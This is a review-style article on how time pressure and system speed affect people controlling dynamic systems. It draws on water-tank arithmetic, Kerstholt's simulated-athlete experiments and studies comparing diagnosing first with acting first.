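# Time pressure and speed mismatch in human control of fast dynamic systems

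## What makes a system too fast for its controller

A person who controls a changing system, such as a furnace, a crowded airspace or the treatment of a patient, has to notice a problem, find its cause, choose a remedy and carry it out before harm occurs. These steps take time, and the system keeps changing while the person works. The delay matters little when trouble develops slowly, but if trouble develops fast enough, even a skilled and attentive person cannot prevent the harm in time. Psychologists have studied this problem in laboratories for decades, often with firefighting, medicine or industrial plant in mind. It also arises in supervising drones and automated cars, in running stock exchanges where computers trade, and in overseeing AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions toward a goal).

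### Dynamic tasks and microworlds

Researchers call work of this kind a dynamic task. *Decision making in a dynamic task environment* (Kerstholt, 1992) uses a short definition, in which the environment changes both by itself and through the decision maker's actions. Most writers require more. According to Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, the American psychologist Ward Edwards proposed three defining characteristics in 1962, and later researchers added a fourth, real time. The usual reference today is a 1992 article by the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer. *Dynamic decision making under uncertainty* (Bjurström and Bakken, 2022) summarises Brehmer's definition, in which a person must make a series of interdependent decisions in real time while the world changes both on its own and in response. Chess without a clock also involves a series of dependent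 decisions, but it lacks the real-time element present when a physician treats a patient whose condition is worsening.

There is little evidence that a running clock alone makes a task harder. Hsiao and Richardson reviewed 33 experiments from 1978 to 1997 and found only one formal test of this, which Brehmer published in 1995. Participants did no worse when a forest fire simulation ran by the clock than when it waited for each decision. Hsiao and Richardson suspected that long delays in the simulation had spoiled performance in both versions. Another possible and simpler explanation is that a clock does no harm as long as people have plenty of time.

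Brehmer's simulated fire was a microworld, a simplified computer simulation of a changing system that researchers use to study how people control it. Kerstholt and Pieters (1994), in *A comparison of decision making behaviour in a static and a dynamic task environment*, mention others that deal with economies, medical care and the forecasting of microbursts, which are sudden violent downdraughts of air. Real emergencies are rare and no two are alike, and researchers would not be allowed to speed up a real fire to study how the fire chief copes. In a microworld they can run the same disturbance at two speeds, hold everything else constant and record when each participant asked for information and when each one acted.

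*The Use of Microworlds to Study Dynamic Decision Making* concedes "some unavoidable sacrifice of realism" in return. A more awkward problem, raised by Kerstholt and Pieters, is that many microworlds are complicated as well as changeable, so when participants do badly it is hard to tell whether the pace was too fast for them or they never understood the system. Brehmer lists the rate of change as just one of the ways such tasks differ, alongside complexity, the quality and delay of feedback, the match between the process under control and the process that controls it, and how far people can delegate decisions. Isolating speed therefore requires a very simple task, such as the one Kerstholt built, in which participants watch a runner's fitness on a single graph.

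### Deadlines and moving systems

Before this work, most of what psychologists knew about time pressure came from experiments that gave people a fixed time to make a choice. According to Kerstholt's summary, people under such deadlines process information faster, take fewer risks and give more weight to an option's drawbacks. They also switch to cruder rules, such as rejecting any option that fails on one point, whatever its other strengths. They become less accurate, though some researchers regarded the cruder rules as a sensible use of scarce time because they save a lot of effort for a modest loss of accuracy.

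In a dynamic task, time pressure comes from the system. Kerstholt defines it as the speed at which the system develops towards some negative consequence. Here, "system speed" means that speed when nobody intervenes.

An experimenter announces a deadline, but the controller of a moving system usually has to estimate the remaining time from how fast things are getting worse. In a moving system, harm can also build up before time runs out, as it does when a patient is deteriorating, whereas a deadline has no effect until it passes. Participants in an experiment cannot move the deadline, but a controller can sometimes gain time with a partial remedy, such as half-closing a valve, that slows the system down enough to allow a better one.

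### Time available and time required

Three simple relations describe the position of the controller:

- time available = distance to the harmful state ÷ system speed
- time required = noticing + diagnosing + deciding + acting + the delay before the action works
- latest safe starting distance = system speed × time required

A speed mismatch occurs when the time required to prevent harm exceeds the time available. In terms of distance, the system is already past the last point at which a response could safely start when the trouble begins.

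A water tank has 40 cm of headroom, and its operator needs 15 seconds to stop the water rising. At 2 cm per second, the water reaches the rim in 20 seconds. It climbs 30 cm during the operator's 15 seconds, so the operator must start by the time it is 30 cm below the rim, which leaves 5 seconds to spare. At 4 cm per second, the operator would need 60 cm of headroom. The water reaches the rim in 10 seconds, so the tank overflows 5 seconds before the operator can stop the rise, even if the operator starts immediately.

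Suppose the 15 seconds consist of 2 for the operator to notice the rise, 6 to find the cause, 2 to decide, 1 to turn a valve, and 4 for the valve to stop the flow. Perfect alertness would remove only the first 2 seconds. In the other 13, the level would still rise 52 cm at the higher speed, which is more than the 40 cm available. Working faster could prevent an overflow in principle, and people do work faster under time pressure, but the valve would still take 4 seconds. To finish in 10 seconds, the operator would have to diagnose and decide in 3 seconds instead of the usual 8. Otherwise, somebody has to increase the headroom to 60 cm or limit the inflow so that the level rises by less than about 2.7 cm per second (40 cm divided by 15 seconds).

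Kerstholt made a similar calculation for the simulated runner, whose fitness starts at 100 and who collapses when it reaches 0. At the fastest rate of decline, 2 points per second, a participant who waits until fitness falls to 25 has 12.5 seconds left before the collapse, but one request for information and one treatment take 15 seconds in total.

The delay before an action takes effect is a property of the equipment, so training the operator cannot shorten it. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder study such delays, which they call time constants, in a simulated forest fire. The fire keeps spreading while the crews travel, so a chief who sends only enough crews for its current size will have sent too few by the time they arrive.

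Fires also accelerate, so dividing distance by present speed overestimates the time available. If the water starts 40 cm below the rim, rising at 2 cm per second and gaining 0.2 cm per second every second, the operator's first estimate is still 20 seconds, but the water reaches the rim in a little over 12. An operator who needs 15 seconds appears to have 5 to spare, but the task was a speed mismatch from the start.

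### How many corrections fit

A decision cycle is one pass through noticing, diagnosing, deciding, acting and seeing the result. It closely resembles the observe-orient-decide-act loop used in military writing, which came from the American strategist John Boyd and which Brehmer adopted and developed in his later work, as Bjurström and Bakken describe. Dividing the time available by the time required gives roughly the number of cycles a controller gets. At half a centimetre per second, the tank's operator has 80 seconds, enough for five full cycles, but at 2 cm per second the operator has time for only one and a third.

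An argument about judgment in general shows why the number matters so much. Hogarth (1981), in *Beyond discrete biases*, asked what changes if judgment is treated as a continuous process, and doubted how far theories of one-off choices then apply. Hogarth (2023), a lecture titled *Reflections on judgmental ability*, gives a numerical example in which a target is one tenth as wide as it is distant. Somebody who fires once, in a random direction within the half-circle facing the target, hits it with a probability of 0.032. Somebody who walks towards it and checks the direction now and then will almost certainly arrive, with hardly any skill at prediction, because they can still correct every adjustment except the last.

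On this view, people cope with dynamic tasks mainly because they can correct themselves, and a fast system gives them fewer chances to do so. As the number of cycles falls towards one, the task becomes more like a single decision. Kerstholt and Pieters predicted this effect when they compared a dynamic task with a version that allowed only one diagnosis. The dynamic version gave better outcomes when the system was slow, but not when it was fast.

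Hogarth's walker has the advantage of seeing the target at every step. In Brehmer's early experiments, people were poor at handling systems with long feedback delays. A controller who cannot yet see what the last action did may have time to act again, but has no basis for a correction.

### The judgment-action dilemma

Kerstholt points out that at every moment the controller of a dynamic task can either act, gather more information, or wait. Each option takes time. *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* describes monitoring a system and controlling it as competing for the same limited attention. The judgment-action dilemma is the choice between using scarce time to learn more and using it to act.

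The research literature has names for the two ways of resolving it, which go back to Kleinmuntz and Thomas, in *The value of action and inference in dynamic decision making*, an experiment with simulated patients. A judgment-oriented strategy gathers information about the cause before taking any action. An action-oriented strategy tries an action at once and uses its visible effect to choose the next. Kerstholt (1994), in *Decision making in a dynamic situation*, gives the example of a physician who can either order tests to find the likeliest disorder or start with antibiotics, watch what happens, and go on from there. (In most of the early experiments people looked first, including when acting first would have served them better.)

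Which strategy is better depends on the system's speed, as the tank example shows. Suppose the rise has three equally likely causes, each with its own remedy, and a wrong remedy does no harm. An operator who skips the diagnosis takes 9 seconds to complete the first attempt and 7 seconds for each one after that.

| Speed of the water | Diagnosing first | Acting first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm per second | time to diagnose and to correct mistakes | time to try all three remedies |
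| 2 cm per second | one attempt, with a diagnosis behind it | two attempts, a 2 in 3 chance |
| 4 cm per second | too late | one attempt, a 1 in 3 chance |

When the water is slow, the operator can either diagnose first or guess blindly, and both strategies work. At 2 cm per second, the operator should diagnose first if the diagnosis is right more than two times in three. At 4 cm per second, a blind guess is a poor option but the only one that can succeed. Above about 4.4 cm per second, even a guess comes too late.

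Waiting can help because some changes are false alarms that correct themselves without intervention, as when a surge in the pipe raises the water level for a few seconds and then subsides. A controller who waits avoids interfering needlessly, and the wait does no harm as long as it is shorter than the time available minus the time required. In the tank, this allowance is 5 seconds at the lower speed, but there is none at the higher speed. Kerstholt also notes the opposite policy, which is to start diagnosing at the first sign of a decline. This leaves the most time for diagnosis but raises the risk of interfering with a system that would have recovered.

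The assumption that a wrong remedy does no harm is optimistic. Kerstholt's example of the dilemma outside the laboratory is the American warship *Vincennes*, which in 1988 detected an approaching aircraft that its crew could not easily identify as military or civil. The commander had a few minutes in which he could wait to learn more, but a hostile aircraft would have come closer to his ship in the meantime. He shot the aircraft down, and it turned out to be an airliner. An action-oriented strategy depends on being able to try something else when an action proves wrong, which was no longer possible once the aircraft had been shot down.

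### Controlling a system and supervising the automation that controls it

In the example so far, a person turns the valve. In many modern systems, a machine turns it and the person supervises, watching the automation and stepping in if it fails. This changes both sides of the comparison between the system's speed and the controller's.

A float switch on the tank could shut the inlet within one second whenever the water comes within 40 cm of the rim. Water rising at 4 cm per second would then rise at most another 4 cm before stopping. This would remove a speed mismatch that no operator could overcome, so the plant's owners could reasonably run it at 4 cm per second all day.

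Then the float sticks. The supervisor has the same 40 cm as the operator had but a harder job, because the supervisor must first notice that something has not happened. Diagnosis also takes longer, since the fault may now lie in the switch as well as in the pump or the drain. The supervisor therefore needs more than 15 seconds but has only 10. At this speed only the automation can control the plant, so the supervisor cannot serve as its backup.

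With a main shut-off that stops all inflow, the supervisor would not need to diagnose the cause, but every false alarm would stop the plant. If deciding, reaching the control and closing the valve still take 7 seconds, the supervisor has 3 seconds to notice that the switch has failed.

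## The athlete task: when people step in as the system speeds up

Anyone who knows a tank's dimensions can calculate the last safe moment to start. Most controllers lack such figures and have to decide when to start by watching how things develop. José Kerstholt, a researcher at the Dutch research organisation TNO, studied how people make this decision, using a microworld so simple that they could get little else wrong. Kerstholt first described the task in a 1992 TNO report, and the journal *Acta Psychologica* published the study in 1994.

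### The runner on the screen

The participant looks after an imaginary athlete running a race. A graph on a computer screen shows the athlete's fitness, which starts at 100. From time to time, the fitness level begins to fall at a steady rate, with some random jitter, and if it reaches 0 the athlete collapses.

Three of the possible causes of a decline in fitness are physical: dehydration, overheating and an overloaded heart. Each has a single remedy (water, cooling and rest respectively), and the athlete will collapse without it. The fourth possibility is a false alarm, in which fitness recovers on its own after dropping to about 48 on average. A false alarm and a real problem look the same at first. Two in three declines were false alarms, but Kerstholt did not tell the participants this.

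The participant can check one physical cause at a time. Asking the athlete a question, such as whether she is thirsty, takes 2 seconds, while a measurement takes 4 seconds and gives an exact value. Asking can mislead, because the athlete notices no symptoms until her fitness has dropped to about 60. Before then, she will deny being thirsty even if she is badly dehydrated. Once the cause is clear, the participant still has to work out how many litres of water or seconds of rest will bring the athlete's fitness back to 100. The athlete is out of the race during every check and treatment.

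Kerstholt deliberately made the medical part of the task easy. One abnormal measurement identifies the cause, so a participant who loses an athlete has probably not misunderstood the system. The hard part is choosing when to make the first check.

Fitness fell by 0.5, 1 or 2 points per second, so an athlete in perfect condition would collapse after 200, 100 or 50 seconds if nobody intervened.

### Asking early or waiting

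Before running the experiment, Kerstholt calculated how two extreme policies would perform. She assumed that a check takes 5 seconds, that a treatment takes 10, and that every false alarm has ended by the time fitness reaches 25.

A participant who asks early checks one cause at a fitness of 75, another at 50 and the last at 25. One decline in three is real, and the right cause is equally likely to turn up at any of the three checks, so each of these cases makes up one ninth of all declines. They take 15, 20 and 25 seconds, treatment included. In the other two thirds, the false alarms, the participant makes two checks before fitness recovers, which takes 10 seconds. The average is

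(15 + 20 + 25) ÷ 9 + 10 × 2/3 = 13.3 seconds per decline.

A participant who waits until 25 before checking anything spends no time on false alarms. Only the first part of the sum remains, so the average time drops to 6.7 seconds. Waiting saves a lot of time, but the number of athletes lost as a result depends on the speed.

| Speed of decline | Time left at fitness 25 | Athletes lost by asking early | Athletes lost by waiting |
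|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points per second | 50 seconds | none | none |
| 1 point per second | 25 seconds | none | 1 decline in 9 |
| 2 points per second | 12.5 seconds | none | 1 decline in 3 |

At the middle speed, a participant who waits runs out of time if the cause turns up only at the third check, because three checks and a treatment take the full 25 seconds and Kerstholt counts a tie as a collapse. At the highest speed, the 12.5 seconds left are too few for even one check and one treatment, so a participant who waits loses every athlete who has something wrong with her. These athletes account for one decline in three.

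By the same timings, asking early is slightly less safe than Kerstholt's figures suggest. At the highest speed, a participant who makes the third check at 25 also needs 15 seconds but has only 12.5. The policy works if the participant skips that check. By then all the false alarms have recovered and two causes have been ruled out, so the problem must be the third, and treating it at once takes 10 seconds. Skipping the check also lowers the average time slightly, to 12.8 seconds.

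With or without that correction, the best policy depends on how fast fitness falls. A sensible participant would wait when it falls slowly and ask earlier when it falls fast. Kerstholt predicted that people would do this and would also work faster under pressure.

### What people did in 1992

Twenty students from the University of Utrecht took part in the first experiment. At each speed, they each looked after four athletes with a real problem, with eight false alarms mixed in. Kerstholt paid them 40 guilders and promised another 50 to whoever lost the least time. A second group of 20 did the same task, but their pay depended directly on what they did. They started with 30 guilders, earned 2.50 for each correct treatment and lost 5 for each collapse. Asking the athlete a question cost 0.25, taking a measurement cost 0.50, and a wrong dose carried a small penalty.

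| | 0.5 points per second | 1 point per second | 2 points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: seconds from information to treatment | 12.69 | 10.98 | 7.83 |
| Experiment 1: share of real problems handled correctly | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Experiment 2: seconds from information to treatment | 13.29 | 9.47 | 8.69 |
| Experiment 2: share of real problems handled correctly | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

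Participants in both groups worked faster as the system sped up. They spent most of the time between receiving the decisive information and giving the treatment calculating the dose, and their doses were no less accurate at the highest speed than at the lowest.

In the first experiment, people made their first check at the same fitness level whatever the speed. Kerstholt suggests that they may have waited until about 55 because they had learned during practice that most declines reverse between 55 and 35. An athlete at 55 has 110 seconds left before fitness reaches zero if it falls by half a point per second, but 27.5 seconds if it falls by 2 points per second. By waiting for the same level, participants therefore had over 80 seconds less at the faster rate, and they made up only about 5 of those seconds by working faster. At the highest speed, making the first check at 75 would have given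 them 10 more seconds, about twice what they gained by working faster.

The remaining 27.5 seconds were just enough for a typical participant. Three checks at Kerstholt's assumed 5 seconds each, plus the average treatment time of 7.83 seconds, take nearly 23 seconds. Anyone a little slower than average, or slower to react to the dip, would lose an athlete whose problem was the last one checked.

Some collapses happened even when participants stepped in early. In the first experiment, about a third of the collapses at the highest speed happened because participants asked the athlete how she felt while her fitness was still high, and believed her answer. Stepping in early helps only if reliable information is already available. At 2 points per second, fitness takes 20 seconds to fall from 100 to 60, and until then only the slower, more exact measurement is useful. Yet participants did not take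 measurements more often as the speed rose.

The second experiment tested whether the bonus had encouraged gambling. A prize for only one student in 20 rewards risk, because someone who stops the athlete during every false alarm is unlikely to win it. With money at stake on every decline, people did start their checks at a higher fitness level as the speed rose, but the increase was too small. They still treated the athlete at ever lower fitness levels, and collapses rose about as steeply as before. At the highest speed, late starts accounted for 89% of collapses.

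### False alarms and the habit of waiting

People who have seen many declines reverse by themselves have a reason to hold back. In February 1994 Kerstholt reported an experiment that tested this by varying how often a decline was a false alarm. The rate was one in four for some participants, half for others, and three in four for the rest. The 30 students, again from Utrecht, each saw 30 declines at each of three speeds.

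This version was much faster, with 25, 12.5 or 8.3 seconds from full fitness to collapse. The diagnosis was also less certain, because none of the four symptoms the students could ask about proved the cause. For instance, an athlete with a temperature problem was red in the face nine times out of ten, but so were some athletes with other problems. The students first practised matching symptoms to causes until they made almost no mistakes, and this time Kerstholt told them the exact probabilities.

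As the speed rose, participants again worked faster but again waited for about the same fraction of the available time before stepping in. With a straight-line decline, this means waiting for about the same fitness level. A participant who always steps in at a fitness level of 60 has 15, 7.5 and 5 seconds left at the three speeds. The average time from asking about a symptom to giving a treatment fell from 9.19 seconds to 6.0 and then to 4.51. The margin therefore shrinks from almost 6 seconds at the lowest speed to half a second at the highest, even though the participant is working twice as fast. The share of real problems that ended in collapse rose from 0.10 to 0.19 and then to 0.29.

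More frequent false alarms raised the risk of collapse during a real problem about as much as a threefold increase in speed did. The more false alarms people expected, the longer they waited to step in. The share of real problems that ended in collapse rose from 10% in the group with the fewest false alarms to 17% and then 31% in the groups with more.

The effect of false alarms looks more favourable when measured by total losses. A group that sees many false alarms sees few real problems, so it has fewer athletes to lose. Multiplying each group's collapse rate by its share of real problems gives about 8 lost athletes per 100 declines in all three groups. People in effect took more risk with each real problem as real problems became rarer. Raising the speed did increase total losses, because the number of real problems stayed the same while the share that ended in collapse almost tripled.

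Kerstholt thought two other findings went beyond this kind of trade-off. With more false alarms, people took longer to apply a treatment after getting the answer to a question, and they made worse use of the symptoms they had asked about. She suspected that they were bored, or unwilling to put effort into a task that usually needed no intervention. But the students with the most false alarms also had the least practice with real problems. They met only seven or eight at each speed, compared with 22 or 23 in the group with the fewest false alarms.

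Kerstholt's scoring method may partly explain the evidence for worse diagnosis. In a companion study, Kerstholt and Pieters compared each choice with the most likely of four explanations, one of which was a false alarm. If the February study used the same method, the most likely explanation would often have been a false alarm when three in four alarms were false, and a participant who correctly treated a sick athlete would then have lost marks. The share of treatments that were actually wrong did not differ reliably between the groups.

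### Was waiting a mistake?

The number of collapses alone is not enough to determine whether people waited too long, because every check during a false alarm reduced earnings. A participant who never lost an athlete might still have earned less than one who lost a few.

For the highest speed in the second 1992 experiment, Kerstholt calculated that someone measuring at 75, 50 and 25 could expect to lose 0.17 guilders per decline. Even a good policy lost money, because checking during a false alarm costs money and earns nothing. Participants lost an average of 1.18 guilders, and she concluded that they had taken too much risk. This would be strong evidence if both figures were per decline, but she does not state whether the 1.18 is per decline or for all 12 declines at that speed.

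A loss of 1.18 guilders per decline is hard to believe given the other results. Participants treated 76% of the real problems correctly and lost the other 24% of these athletes, for a gain of 0.70 guilders per real problem, or 0.23 per decline, before paying for information and wrong doses. To lose 1.18 per decline, they would have had to spend about 1.40 on every decline, including false alarms. That is nearly the price of measuring all three causes each time, and people who waited until many false alarms were about to reverse are very unlikely to have bought that much information. If 1.18 is the total for the 12 declines, the loss is 0.10 per decline, and the participants did slightly better than the policy she recommends.

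The prices in the experiment also suggest that asking earlier and waiting would have earned similar amounts at the highest speed. Saving an athlete who would otherwise have collapsed was worth 7.50 guilders, the 5 not lost plus the 2.50 earned. At the highest speed, preventing every collapse would thus have gained 1.80 guilders per real problem. There were two false alarms for each real problem, and measuring twice during each false alarm cost 2 guilders in total. Participants were probably already paying for some of those checks, so asking earlier might have earned slightly more. At the two lower speeds, preventing every collapse would have gained only about 1 guilder and 0.2 guilders per real problem, and waiting was the better policy.

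If participants did wait too long, they had little chance of finding out. Kerstholt did not show them a running total of their earnings, in practice or in the experiment, because she was interested in how people choose a policy rather than how they learn one. They knew what a collapse and a check cost, but not that two in three declines were false alarms. Although they could see an athlete collapse, they could not see how much they had saved by ignoring the declines that reversed.

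The February 1994 experiment also tested whether people waited for a particular level because they had learned where false alarms reverse. For half of the participants, false alarms always reversed at 50. For the rest, they could reverse anywhere between 100 and 0, so these participants could not tell for certain from any level on the graph whether the problem was real. Both groups waited about equally long. Kerstholt took this to mean that people were weighing costs against risks rather than waiting for a known turning point. But with 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

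Kerstholt took a less favourable view when she published the study in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* in 1995. For the article, she built a mathematical model of the task and compared people's behaviour with the best available policy. Contrary to that policy, participants had changed how much they intervened when the likelihood of a false alarm changed, but not when time pressure did. She concluded that people adapt less well in dynamic tasks than experiments with static tasks had suggested. Unlike the payoff comparison, this criticism does not depend on one average from 20 students.

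A simulation by Kerstholt (1994), in *Learning effects on strategy selection in a dynamic task environment*, suggests the opposite, since starting at 50 gave a higher payoff than starting at 75 when false alarms always reversed at 50. That result is puzzling at the fastest speed, because an athlete at 50 has 4.2 seconds left, less than the 5 seconds the simulation allowed for a treatment.

### How firm the finding is

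In all the studies, people worked faster when the system sped up, but more athletes still collapsed. The findings on timing are less consistent. Kerstholt writes in the February 1994 report that participants in all the earlier experiments had waited for the same fitness level before stepping in, but this overlooks the paid group of 1992. In the training study that included the simulation, each participant worked at only one speed, and those under time pressure did start relatively sooner. Perhaps people who face several speeds in one session settle on a single rule that is tolerable at every speed. The safest conclusion is that people adjust their starting point too little, and sometimes not at all.

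The samples were small. Each 1992 experiment had 80 real problems per speed, so the drop from 0.95 to 0.78 in the first amounts to about 14 athletes. The report also gives the same test statistic for the rise in collapses in both experiments, which looks like a copying error in one of them. There is little doubt that collapses rose, since the rise appeared in two separate groups of students in 1992 and again in 1994.

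The companion study by Kerstholt and Pieters helps separate the effect of waiting from the effect of speed. They gave 12 students the athlete task with 16, 8 or 4 seconds to collapse. Another 24 diagnosed the same disorders within the same times, but with no graph and only one attempt. These 24 earned about the same at every speed. The dynamic version lost its advantage because the 12 with the graph earned less as the system sped up.

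Kerstholt and Pieters suggest that waiting itself created time pressure, because somebody who waits to see whether a decline reverses has less time left if it does not. At the highest speed, the students with the graph also chose worse questions. The most informative question was whether the athlete felt sick, and the share of these students who asked it first fell from 36% at the lowest speed to 17% at the highest. Among students without the graph, the share rose from 52% to 60%. Both groups had learned the same symptoms, so the students with the graph were probably failing to use what they knew.

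Independent repetitions of the athlete task are hard to find. The nearest later work, also from TNO, uses a ship instead of a runner. In the first of two experiments in *Fault management in supervisory control*, 39 maritime students diagnosed faults in a ship's systems, some of which turned out to be false alarms. The false alarms changed how often the students looked at each system and made them slower to solve problems. This fits the slower work in the February 1994 study, and these students knew something about the job, but the experiment concerned false alarms rather than system speed.

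Another ship experiment, *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, gave participants four systems to supervise, in which several faults could occur at once. While diagnosing one fault, participants generally ignored the other systems. They tended not to interrupt a search they had begun, even though stabilising the other faults first would have given them more time for diagnosis.

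## The medical and athlete tasks: diagnosing first or acting first

A controller who decides to step in can start with either a check or a remedy. In the water tank example, a sensible operator would diagnose first when the water moved slowly and guess at a remedy when it moved fast. Research on deadlines gives some reason to expect people to make this switch without being told to.

### Simpler rules under a deadline

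The best-known work on the subject is by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson. They treated every way of choosing as a series of small mental steps, such as reading a value, adding or comparing, and measured effort by counting the steps. Suppose somebody has to choose between four flats that differ in five respects. Weighing everything takes 59 steps, because the person must read 20 values, multiply each by its importance, make 16 additions and compare the four totals. Taking the flat that scores best on the most important point takes seven steps (four readings and three comparisons) and will often lead to the same flat. The view that people use their time sensibly when they switch to cruder rules under a deadline rests on this reasoning. They usually switch only when working faster and looking at less information no longer save enough time.

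Responses to a deadline also depend on the task. In *Effects of time-pressure on decision-making under uncertainty* (2000), participants read about risky situations and chose between a safe action and a risky one, half of them against a deadline. Those with a deadline felt more anxious and more energetic, and they coped in several ways. The deadline's effect on their willingness to take risks depended on the situation, particularly on how much effort the safe action required. The common finding that deadlines make people cautious may therefore not hold in every situation.

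Someone choosing between flats needs some information to apply even the crudest sensible rule. In a dynamic task, the controller can simplify much further by acting without consulting any information. If people simplify under pressure in dynamic tasks as they do under deadlines, they should move from a judgment-oriented strategy to an action-oriented one as the system speeds up.

### Simulated patients

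The first studies of this choice used simulated patients. *Cognitive Heuristics and Feedback in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Kleinmuntz, 1985) used computer programs instead of people to diagnose and treat the patients. Some programs followed rules of thumb like those psychologists had found in human judgment. A program based on statistical decision theory set the upper limit of performance, and one that used random trial and error set the lower limit.

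Kleinmuntz then varied the task to see what affected the programs' performance. Features connected with feedback had more influence than how strongly a symptom points to a disease or how common each disease is, the two factors that earlier research had emphasized most. A rule of thumb could do well or badly with the same diseases and symptoms, depending on what the decision maker could learn from the patient's response.

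Two years later, Kleinmuntz and Thomas gave a similar task to human participants, who had to choose treatments for patients with an unknown disease. Some had a decision aid that made patients' responses to treatment easier to interpret. The experiment also varied how risky the treatments were, and therefore how much chance participants had to make up for a mistake. Clearer responses and less risky treatments should both favour treating at once.

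Both changes affected performance. Yet most participants did not use an action-oriented strategy, even where it would have given better results. Bakken (1989), in *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games*, notes that information was abundant in this task and that people relied too much on inference. The medical setting may have encouraged this, because most people expect a doctor to diagnose before prescribing.

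### Does practice change the strategy?

Participants in these early experiments had little practice, so they may not have had the chance to discover which strategy worked. Kerstholt tested this explanation with the athlete task in a study reported in June 1994. Half of the 40 students in Utrecht looked after an athlete whose fitness would fall from 100 to 0 in 25 seconds. For the other half, the same fall would take 8.3 seconds. Within each group, half the students practised for 15 minutes without seeing how much money they were making, and the others practised for 30 minutes and saw a running total.

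Each student then dealt with 30 declines. Half were false alarms, which reversed when fitness reached 50. Of the real problems, 60% were metabolic and required a drink, 20% were temperature problems and required cooling, and 20% were circulation problems and required rest. As in the February experiment, the students could ask about four symptoms (a red face, sickness, tiredness and thirst), none of which proved the cause. A question cost 0.50 guilders, a treatment 1 guilder and a collapse 5 guilders, while a correct treatment earned 2.50 guilders.

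Before the experiment, Kerstholt compared two computer strategies in 5,000 simulated runs per condition. The judgment-oriented program used all four symptoms to calculate the most probable cause, gave the matching treatment and went on to the next most probable cause if the athlete did not recover. The action-oriented program asked no questions and gave a drink, then cooling, then rest, until something worked. With 1 second allowed for a question and 5 seconds for a treatment, the action-oriented program earned more at every speed.

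Half of the students' choices were action-oriented at both the low and the high speed. Training length also made little difference, with 47% action-oriented choices after the short training and 53% after the long one. Most students kept to one approach throughout, with 14 never asking a question and 16 always beginning with one. The other 10 mixed the two.

Longer practice did make people better at the task. Everyone started with 100 guilders, and the students with more training ended with 97 on average, against 84 for the others. The better-trained students saved more athletes, moved faster from the last question to the treatment, and were more likely to start by asking whether the athlete felt sick, which Kerstholt considered the most informative question. There was also weak evidence that practice protected their reasoning. Only the students with little training drew worse conclusions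 from the symptoms at the high speed, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Kerstholt concluded that people do not switch strategy under time pressure. Each student worked at only one speed, so the result cannot reflect a compromise between several. But because most students did the same thing every time, 20 per speed is a small sample, and the experiment could easily have missed a shift of 20 percentage points between the speeds.

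The running total was also a poor guide to the better strategy. Students who always asked first saw their balance go down without knowing what it would have been if they had treated immediately. To find out, they would have had to try the other strategy for long enough to distinguish its effect from luck.

The June group was readier to act than the students in Kerstholt's previous experiments, who had asked before acting in about 75% of trials. Kerstholt suspected that the difference came from a change in how the students learned the symptoms. After every practice diagnosis, they now found out both what the symptoms suggested and what had really been wrong, which taught them how unreliable the symptoms were. Given the published probabilities, and assuming that the symptoms are independent of one another once the cause is fixed, someone who knew all four symptoms and reasoned perfectly would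 name the right cause in only 63% of declines.

### What fits into 12.5 seconds

Simple arithmetic helps explain why acting first did so well in the simulation, and why asking a question was not always a mistake. At the low speed, an athlete whose fitness has just dropped below 50 has 12.5 seconds left. She must have a real problem, because false alarms always reverse before fitness falls that low. She has enough time for two 5-second treatments, but not three. A drink followed by cooling covers 80% of the real problems.

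Somebody who asks all four questions first has 8.5 seconds left, enough for only one treatment. Their diagnosis would have to be right 80% of the time to match somebody who asks nothing. Excluding false alarms, the best possible diagnosis from these symptoms is right in 75% of cases, so even a perfect reasoner who asked first would lose more athletes.

The simulation did not include a strategy between these extremes. Asking only whether the athlete is red in the face takes 1 second and leaves enough time for two treatments. If she is, the best order is cooling and then a drink. If she is not, the best order is a drink and then rest. The controller can use the answer to choose which of the two rarer problems to leave untreated, and this choice is seldom wrong.

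| Starting at a fitness of 50, low speed | Time used | Real problems treated in time | Average payoff per real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drink, then cooling | up to 10 seconds | 80% | −0.40 guilders |
| Four questions, then one treatment | 9 seconds | 75% at best | −2.38 guilders |
| One question about colour, then up to two treatments | up to 11 seconds | 96% | +0.36 guilders |

By Kerstholt's definition, a student who asked this one question was using a judgment-oriented strategy. With these timings, that student would have outperformed both computer strategies. The finding therefore shows only that acting first worked better than collecting every symptom, which real students rarely did. In the companion study by Kerstholt and Pieters, students asked fewer than 2.5 questions per real problem on average.

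The choice of question also matters. Asking whether the athlete feels sick is a good way to recognise a false alarm while her fitness is still high. If she feels sick, the probability of a false alarm drops from 50% to 17%. Once fitness has fallen below 50, nobody needs help recognising a false alarm, and the answer would never change the first treatment, because a metabolic problem remains the most likely cause either way. Of the four questions, only the one about colour can change the first treatment. The students with more training had learned to ask whether the athlete feels sick, which is the best question for someone who steps in early.

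At the high speed, a fitness of 50 leaves 4.2 seconds before the collapse, which is too short to complete a 5-second treatment, even without a diagnosis first. Kerstholt does not explain how the simulation handled treatments that started before the collapse and would have finished after it. If all of these had failed, each real problem would have cost 6 guilders, or an average of 3 guilders per decline, counting false alarms. The average payoffs Kerstholt plotted all lie between −1.5 and 1.5 guilders, so the program probably counted a treatment as successful if it began before the collapse.

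If the program made the same allowance at the low speed, a third treatment could start after 10 seconds. Trying every treatment would then save every athlete, and asking about colour would waste money. Information is most useful when the controller has time to try some treatments but not all.

For the high speed, a fairer comparison starts at a fitness of 75, with 6.25 seconds left. That is enough time for one treatment, and a drink saves 60% of the athletes with real problems. Asking about colour first just fits in the time and raises the share to 66%. At 7.50 guilders per athlete, the improvement is worth 0.45 guilders per real problem, but the question costs 0.50 guilders every time, including during false alarms, so it is better to act first. The students should therefore have switched from a quick question and two treatments at the low speed to immediate treatment at the high speed.

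### Information that costs money and information that costs time

People do change strategy when the reason to change is presented as a price. Kerstholt (1996), in *The effect of information costs on strategy selection in dynamic tasks*, varied the cost of asking a question about the athlete relative to the cost of a treatment. Participants asked first when information was relatively cheap and acted first when it was relatively expensive. By design, acting first earned the most in every condition. Participants still asked too often, but a higher relative price for information moved them toward the better strategy.

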